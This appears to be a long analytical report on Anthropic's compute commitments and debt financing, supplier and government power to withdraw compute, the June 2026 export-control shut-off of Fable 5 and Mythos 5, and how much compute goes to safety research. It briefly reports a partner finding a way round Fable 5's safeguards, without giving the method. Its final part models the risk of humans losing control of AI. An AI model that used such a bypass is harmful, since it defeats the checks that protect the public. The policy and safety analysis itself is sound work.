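Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so its revenue has to grow by about 70% to cover these payments, before salaries and other costs.

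Growth of 70% isn't much for a company whose revenue rose 47% in that quarter. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale of shares in November raised about $79 billion for the company, and suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares privately. That gives it more than $230 billion, enough to pay the next year's compute bill three times over. The danger comes later in the decade if growth stops while the bills keep rising.

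About $94 billion of Anthropic's reported $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge, so the loss is a poor measure of this danger. The charge arose because investors hold notes they can exchange for shares, and those notes became more valuable as the company did. Anthropic's operating results were close to break-even, with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

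Press accounts conflict on Anthropic's research spending. Kahn writes that the company spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. But Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* both give $8.95 billion for all of Anthropic's compute, including what it used to serve customers. The research portion can't exceed the total, so Kahn's number may be for all research and development costs, including salaries. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the compute spending.

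Very little of Anthropic's future revenue is under contract. Kahn reports that it had about $10.8 billion in contracted future sales in June 2026, or roughly 15% of its compute bill for the year to September 2027. It now offers lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes some of its risk to them.

Recent spending suggests that customers are staying. The business customers Anthropic includes in this measure spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. But a customer whose bill has risen ninefold has more reason to look for a cheaper model. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) found businesses complaining about the cost in June, including one that said some free models were just as good. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so cutbacks by a few of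 them would noticeably reduce it.

### Why memory makers expand slowly

Suppliers also face a newsvendor problem, with even longer lead times. A memory factory approved today will still be producing chips in the 2030s, when AI models may need less memory or a different kind. The manufacturers also remember 2023, when demand slumped, prices collapsed and they cut production. SK Hynix alone had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won that year, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by an executive at the investment company EXANTE. The memory makers are expanding in stages, and the research firm TrendForce expects most of the near-term growth in supply to come from better manufacturing processes rather than many more wafers.

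Market concentration may also contribute to this caution. Three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, and when a large producer expands, it lowers the price of everything else it sells. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each, and selling 10 more would push the price down to $9.50. Its revenue would rise from $1,000 to $1,045, so the extra units would add only $45, although buyers would pay $95 for them. A company could hold back for this reason even if it were certain that demand would last.

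Memory makers would probably build more if customers took on some of the risk, as they do through the prepayments and five-year contracts described earlier. This helps only to a point, because a five-year contract signed in 2026 may expire only two or three years after a new factory opens. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk that today's shortage will end in overcapacity.

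### Orders that overstate demand

Suppliers also have reason to doubt that their orders reflect real demand. Suppose ten companies each need 100 chips but expect to get only half of what they order, so each orders 200. The supplier receives orders for 2,000 chips when its customers need 1,000. If it expands to make 2,000, the companies will get everything they need and cancel the rest, leaving half its output unsold. Ordering the same part from several suppliers at once, as some buyers of transformers may do, also overstates demand.

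Datacentre developers similarly join several grid queues for one site. The memory maker SK Hynix says demand is twice its supply, but that could reflect real need, double ordering or both. Prepaid orders are better evidence of real need, because a customer that cancels loses its advance payment.

Double counting can also happen without anyone ordering twice. An AI developer may promise to rent capacity from a cloud company, which then orders accelerators from Nvidia, and Nvidia reserves memory from SK Hynix. All three commitments depend on demand from the same users, so adding them together counts that demand three times.

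### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Most of the money came from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion in loans for more than 1 GW of TPU systems, and another $15.2 billion for five datacentres that can supply 1.43 GW to their computers.

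At each datacentre, a separate company borrows the money, builds the site and rents it to the neo-cloud Fluidstack, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. The rent repays the lenders, and if Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner, a 378 MW site belonging to the developer TeraWulf, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay towards the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares, and it also gains because the site will run its chips.

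Google's promise at Lake Mariner takes effect only when each lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders against construction delays. TeraWulf has agreed to pay for finishing the buildings. The lenders still charge 7.75% interest, which suggests they see considerable risk even with both promises.

The TPU loans work in a similar way. A company called AI XPV Platform borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the racks in about 16 stages as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, but the most it would have to pay is reportedly $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, and its lenders are repaid last.

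If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $12 billion, the lenders with a guarantee would receive that $12 billion and another $18 billion from Broadcom. The other lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. Broadcom could also take over the lease and look for another user.

Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed debt pays 8.5%, a difference that would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that the guarantee is worth at most that much a year, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

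These arrangements would work least well in an AI slump, when Anthropic would be most likely to default and other companies would have little use for a gigawatt of second-hand accelerators. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, says TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them.

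Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Its argument is good, because investors agreed to much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue surged. But Broadcom guarantees 87% of the TPU debt, so the lending reflects trust in Broadcom at least as much as trust in AI developers. A developer whose suppliers were less willing to help might find borrowing much harder.

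A later deal gives lenders somewhat less protection. In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. If the equipment sold for $30 per $100 of debt, for example, Broadcom would pay $42.50 and the lenders would lose $27.50. Broadcom could owe up to $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

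### When suppliers pay their own customers

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its lease payments, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so its interest costs would rise when it has less revenue to pay them. Certain defaults could also make much of the lease debt payable immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it.

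Critics call this kind of arrangement circular, because a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but it has no more cash than before. It has exchanged chips for shares, and the value of those shares depends on whether the developer eventually finds paying customers.

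Suppliers of chips and cloud computing have invested in AI developers. Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services. According to Anthropic, the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix joined its funding round in May 2026. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent company, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately in November. Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, but the two had not signed a final agreement by December 2025.

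Demand can be real even when suppliers help finance it. Developers do use the chips, and suppliers in other industries also lend to customers. But an investor can't treat Broadcom's sales to Anthropic as independent evidence that Anthropic's business is sound. UA.News puts the potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon at $77 billion, less than a tenth of the $900.9 billion in commitments. Customers will have to provide most of the rest, and if they don't, the suppliers could lose both their sales and their investments.

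### Too much compute or too little

Much of the case that the industry is building too much rests on OpenAI's plans and finances. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 GW of capacity in 2025, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 GW. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by about $1 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew by $3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI's computing deals are based on the assumption that its revenue will eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

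The evidence of a compute shortage is stronger for late 2026 itself. Memory is sold out, old accelerators rent for more than they did several years ago, and Anthropic has had to turn business away. But this doesn't show whether compute will still be short in 2029, when much of the capacity now on order will be running. The memory industry has gone from shortage to surplus within a few years before.

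Either mistake would affect research, and Amodei has described how with a simplified model. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half for research and half for customers, who pay $3 for each dollar of serving compute. If it forecasts demand correctly, it earns $150 billion and makes a profit of $50 billion. The two other rows apply the same assumptions to a bad forecast:

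| Demand | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| As forecast | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 60% above the forecast | $240 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

When demand is higher than expected, the developer has plenty of money and very little research compute. It can hire more safety researchers, but they may not get enough chip time.

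Weak demand would at first have the opposite effect, giving safety teams spare chips for experiments that had been too expensive. But a company that keeps losing money has to cut spending, and it can't cut take-or-pay contracts. Salaries, grants and outside testing are much easier to reduce, so safety teams could end up with plenty of chips and too few people to use them. If the company then defaulted, it could lose the chips too.

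When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would keep investing in safety research and take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Long contracts will make that promise more expensive to keep. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic owes an average of $5.9 billion a month for compute and infrastructure, whether or not it releases a new model. During a delay, it would still earn money from its existing models, and researchers could use some of the idle chips for further safety tests. But if a competitor released a better model in the meantime, customers could leave much sooner than Anthropic could get out of its contracts.

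## Suppliers and governments that can withdraw compute

A take-or-pay contract obliges a developer to pay for compute, but the supplier still controls the chips and may sell a competing AI model. When a company uses its control of an input to keep it from rivals, or to offer it to them only on worse terms, competition lawyers call this foreclosure. It can take several forms:

| Form | What the supplier does | Why it is hard to prove |
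|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Won't sell to a rival | It may really have no spare capacity |
| Lower priority | Serves its own teams first and the rival later | Late deliveries are common in a shortage |
| Higher price | Charges the rival more than other buyers | Large contracts are secret and differ in many ways |
| Cancellation | Ends an existing contract | The contract may not require a reason |

In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. Both reasons may be true, since a supplier that has to turn some customers away in a shortage will probably start with its rivals.

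### Why Anthropic's rivals keep supplying it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic and also develop their own AI models. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies could reduce its access to compute, change the price or limit supply in other ways.

A supplier gains from cutting off a rival only if

G > U + R + S,

where G is the profit its own models would make from the rival's lost customers, U is the profit it would lose on compute, R is the income it would lose from reselling the rival's models, and S is the fall in the value of its shares in the rival.

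Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a developer worth $2 trillion, and makes $6 billion a year from renting it compute and $2 billion a year from reselling its models. If the company cut off the developer's compute and the developer's value fell by a tenth, the company would lose $20 billion on its shares and $8 billion from rentals and resales, or $28 billion in the first year. To profit from the cut-off, it would have to make more than that by selling its own models to the developer's former customers.

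Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, when it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, according to InterCapital. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also shareholders, Fortune (2026) reports. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and cloud providers handled 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Anthropic has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of about $269 billion over the life of their contracts.

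These ties protect Anthropic less in a shortage. If other customers are waiting for the same chips, a cloud company that withdraws them from Anthropic can rent them out again immediately and lose hardly any profit on compute, so U is close to zero. Through resale, the cloud company also deals directly with customers who provide nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and it could steer them to its own models.

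Amazon and Google are very unlikely to refuse to supply Anthropic while they own so much of it, but their shares do less to prevent delays, so lower priority is a realistic risk. If Google gave its own teams new TPUs three months before Anthropic got any, Anthropic's value might hardly change, and Anthropic couldn't easily tell favouritism from a late delivery.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, which also develops AI models, has a 90-day notice period that makes it easier to end, yet Anthropic has come to rely on it more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the original price at $1.25 billion a month. The full price is now about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire monthly compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

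In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, based on documents the agency had ordered the companies to provide. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or a right to part of the developers' revenue, along with some rights to be consulted and some exclusive terms. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

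The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get compute and engineers, make it more expensive for developers to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers' technology and business. They didn't conclude that any company had broken the law. The study describes the deals as they stood before Microsoft invested in Anthropic and before OpenAI began using many more clouds.

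### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI used to depend on one cloud company far more than Anthropic does now. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and then had the right to match any rival's offer of new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

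By the end of 2025 OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. These contracts make it less likely that one cloud company could stop OpenAI's work, but most of the capacity they provide uses Nvidia's chips, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia. It has tried to reduce this dependence by ordering accelerators from AMD and designing its own with Broadcom.

No cloud supplier can withdraw compute from Google, because Google designs its TPUs and owns the datacentres where they run. It can also choose whether new TPUs go to its own researchers or to customers such as Anthropic. But it still depends on Broadcom for help with the design, TSMC for manufacturing and other companies for HBM.

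### Using several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this spread of suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has. If one supplier withdraws, Anthropic can move work to the others only if its software runs well on their chips and they have spare capacity.

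A model's weights are only numbers, so they are easy to copy to another kind of chip, but the software that runs the model is harder to move. Programs for Nvidia's chips usually rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use tools from those companies. For each new type of chip, engineers have to rewrite the kernels, which are small chip-specific programs for the calculations the model repeats most often. They also have to divide the model among the chips differently, because the amount of memory and the links between chips vary, and check that the model's answers are still as good.

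Even an experienced company can make mistakes when running a model on TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains why some of Claude's answers got worse that summer. One mistake made its TPU servers occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another problem involved the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip. Parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so Claude sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word. Anthropic took weeks to find and fix the problems.

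Engineers' pay is a small part of the cost of moving to a different type of chip. Fifty engineers who each cost $1 million a year would cost $25 million for six months. If the developer was paying $500 million a month for the new chips and could use only half their capacity during those six months, it would waste $1.5 billion. A developer that already runs its models on several types of chip avoids most of this delay, which is the main benefit of paying for the extra engineering in advance.

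Using several chips gives much less protection against a failure that affects all of them. Let p be the chance that any one designer stops delivering new chips in a given year for reasons of its own, and q the chance that a shared supplier such as TSMC fails. The chance of losing new deliveries from all three designers is

q + (1 − q)p³.

If three chip designers each have an independent 5% chance of failing to supply a buyer, the chance that all three fail at once is 0.0125%. If they also share a supplier whose failure would stop all three, and it has a 1% chance of failing, the chance rises to about 1.01%. That is some 80 times as high, and adding a fourth chip designer would barely reduce it. These probabilities are invented, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon do all rely on TSMC for logic chips and on the same three companies for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A TSMC failure would stop new deliveries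 but leave existing accelerators running, whereas a cloud company that cancels a contract takes away chips already in use.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

Governments can also withdraw compute, even when the supplier wants to keep selling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as datacentres there began serving Chinese customers.

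On 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or about 20 other countries, or to their subsidiaries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to some chips already abroad, so a foreign datacentre needs permission to start using them for a restricted customer.

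The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which comes to about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

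That is enough for many experiments but far too little for a frontier training run. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. With 750 such chips, the same run would take about five months, and frontier models now take much more compute to train. A Chinese company might stay below the limit by renting chips at several sites, which could be enough to serve customers. This would not work for a single training run, because BIS adds up the capacity of datacentres that share work.

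The United States can pressure datacentre owners in Malaysia by threatening to withhold the chips they will want to buy later, though it can't switch off the ones they already have. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Some may drop their Chinese customers sooner, because BIS also argues that its rules have forbidden renting chips to these companies since 2023.

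This argument is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. But a datacentre operator that needs BIS licences for its next chips may not want to fight BIS in court.

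Suppose a Chinese developer releases a major model every six months and rents half of its computing capacity abroad. If its release schedule depended only on compute, losing the rented half would double the time between releases to a year.

The real effect could be smaller because some datacentres may get licences and Chinese accelerators can replace part of the lost capacity. The developer could also keep serving its existing models on fewer chips and delay new ones.

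### The summer 2026 shut-off

Five months before the chip rule, the US government used export law to restrict access to an American company's models. In early June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

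Anthropic couldn't quickly build a way to sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, give most of the dates that followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic received the order |
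| 26 June | Commerce let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic began to restore public access to Fable 5 |

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. The government said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

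*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the partner was reportedly Amazon. If so, one of Anthropic's main suppliers and shareholders provided the evidence that led to the shut-off. Amazon had good reason to report a dangerous flaw, and it also lost the use of both models on its own cloud, so this isn't a sign of foreclosure. But a supplier that knows a customer's product well can harm the customer without restricting its access to chips.

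Anthropic kept its computing capacity throughout the ban and could use it for other models and research. During a longer ban, it would have had to pay most of its compute bill without income from its two best models.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually requires. Just Security reports that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

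Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security.

Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order's legality therefore depends partly on whether letting someone use Fable 5 releases its technology. The Harvard essay argues that it probably doesn't, since users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

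Commerce could reply that a competitor can collect many of a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run. Even so, the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible. Some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers, and most customers don't ask for anything like that.

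The strongest legal case is for controlling the weights. Ordinary customers never receive them, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to settle the question.

The government can also restrict a model without a formal order. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to partners the administration had approved. Anthropic had lost its two best models two weeks earlier, so the request must have been hard to refuse.

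### Did foreign evaluators lose access?

The order covered foreign organisations as well as individuals, with no exception for governments or safety testers. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said Britain had lost the models "by a decision taken in another country" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

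ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is the clearest case of an affected foreign tester. Anthropic had invited it to join Project Glasswing, which lets about 200 organisations use advanced models to look for security flaws. ENISA met Anthropic on 11 June and learned the next day that it would not get access, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. It therefore lost its promised place before it had begun any testing.

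According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then. The order lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have caused the whole delay.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute was still allowed to test Mythos 5 when the model was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations. It isn't clear whether the institute could use the model between 12 and 26 June, when Anthropic had switched it off for all customers. The institute missed the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 two months after the June controls had ended, so those controls can't have been the direct cause.

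Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in an AI crisis. This is a good argument against a long ban, but the known harm to testing in June was small. A longer order would also have required American evaluators to keep any foreign staff without permanent residence away from the models.

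### How long a buyer can last

A buyer is dependent on a supplier if

T > N + B,

where T is the time needed to find a replacement, N is the notice the supplier gives, and B is how long the buyer can manage after supply stops.

If SpaceXAI cancelled Anthropic's compute supply with 90 days' notice and no other company had spare chips, Anthropic might have to wait for a new datacentre. Building one takes one to three years, so the gap after the notice period would be 9 to 33 months. Anthropic could survive by limiting customers' use and postponing research, but it would lose sales every month. If another cloud company had enough spare capacity, the cancellation might cause little harm.

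| Buyer and supplier | Time to replace | How long the buyer can manage |
|---|---|---|
| A business that uses Fable 5 | Hours if it has tested another model, perhaps weeks if not | Often less than a day |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | Up to 1–3 years in a shortage | 90 days' notice, then with fewer customers or less research |
| Google and TSMC | Several years | Existing chips keep running, but growth soon stops |
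| ENISA and Anthropic | No replacement, as only Anthropic has the weights | Until a newer model makes the test out of date |

ITPro cites a poll of 500 American executives in which 47% said their companies would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Zapier, the automation company that ran the poll, sells software that works with many AI services, so it stands to gain from such worries. In June Anthropic's customers could still switch to its older models, which most of them had used until a few days before, and losing access to all of the company's models would have been a much harder test.

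Buyers can prepare by shortening T or lengthening B. A business can keep a second model tested and ready, and a developer can write its software for several chips or ask for a longer notice period. Governments have fewer quick options. Britain has set up a £500 million fund for British AI developers, who could eventually provide a replacement for American models. But they will still need accelerators, and the United States can restrict exports of those too.

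## How much scarce compute reaches safety research

Even a developer that keeps all its suppliers has to decide how much of its compute to use for safety research. This part is called safety compute. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety research took about 6% of its research compute, though the figure depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

### Why safety compute is hard to count

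Much safety work also makes models more capable. Suppose a developer spends 6% of its research compute on work that helps only safety, 14% on work that helps safety and capability equally, and 80% on work that helps only capability. Its safety share is 6% if the shared work counts as capability, 13% if the shared work is split evenly, and 20% if the shared work counts as safety.

Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) are stricter and count anything with a positive effect on capability as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026) also prefer to label too much work as capability rather than too little, because they want a definition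 for limiting capability research and companies would exploit a loose one. A strict definition suits that purpose but understates how much safety work gets done.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job with its owner, chip type, running time, code and data. A company would convert the hours on different chips to one unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would check the results.

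They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed all the compute Anthropic allots to safety. An audit that accurate could detect that a company had secretly moved a third of its compute into capability research, but it couldn't show whether safety's share had risen from 4% to 6%.

### Anthropic's estimate

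Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose compute partly because it is easier to verify than most other research inputs.

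Safety research took about 6% of all research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to an estimate reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It took about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself, so its share of compute for the remaining research must have been below 6%.

One week is a short sample, and safety's share of compute can change even when safety teams' use does not. Suppose safety teams use 60 units of compute every week. If all research together uses 1,000 units during a large training run, safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and total use drops to 600, the share rises to 10%. The job labels were also only a best effort, since Anthropic doesn't normally plan its compute job by job.

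Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use made up 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that is right and the week in July was typical, safety's share of the total was about 4%, or roughly $360 million in six months.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic says some safety research relies more on human expertise. Fifty people who design tests and read a model's answers may use less compute than five who train models.

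### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured to date for controlling AI much smarter than people. The promise didn't cover compute it secured later. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time and its compute doubled every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026, and the promised 20 units would be 2.5% of the total.

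OpenAI gave the work to a new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and the company moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Leike said publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

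The pledge had no public schedule and named nobody to check it, so outsiders had to rely on what former employees said. Later commitments haven't fixed this. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent audits of their safety controls but doesn't specify an amount of compute for safety research.

### Who should give up compute for safety

When the supply of chips is fixed, giving more compute to safety research leaves less for other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer and a regulator who wants to reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

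The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, while the developer's compute doubles every six months. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

The danger in each month is

λ = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S),

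where h is the danger of having a model of the current ability in use, k is the danger of moving to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. If H is the total of λ over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Safety knowledge grows in proportion to

½ + ½√(s/5),

where s is safety's share of compute in percent. Half the learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers can learn from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and even giving safety all the compute would make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

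Taking compute from capability research delays every later model, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. It also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that becomes available when the frontier is finished and capability research stops. Taking compute from customers instead reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models.

How much that last delay matters depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. Gan finds that customers are the better source of safety compute if they would hold more than 63.5% of all compute once the frontier is finished. Below that share, capability research should give up some too. Customers would hold 95% if they could use everything research released, so the safety compute should come from them. If they could use none of it, they would stay at 45%, and research should contribute as well.

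### Where the fall from 75 to 51 percent comes from

In Gan's baseline, customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If the developer keeps its compute shares constant throughout, this frees enough compute to raise safety's share from 5% to nearly 15%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

Making the same sacrifice early lowers it to 51%. Safety research then starts with more than a third of the compute, and its share falls back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less while models are weaker and there is less compute.

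These percentages follow from assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the same policy lowers the risk to 14%.

The productivity of safety research matters even more. Gan set it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and nobody has measured the real value. The table shows what happens to a constant rule that gives safety 14.5% of compute when one assumption changes:

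| Assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Danger continues after the frontier is finished | 99.98% | 99.25% |

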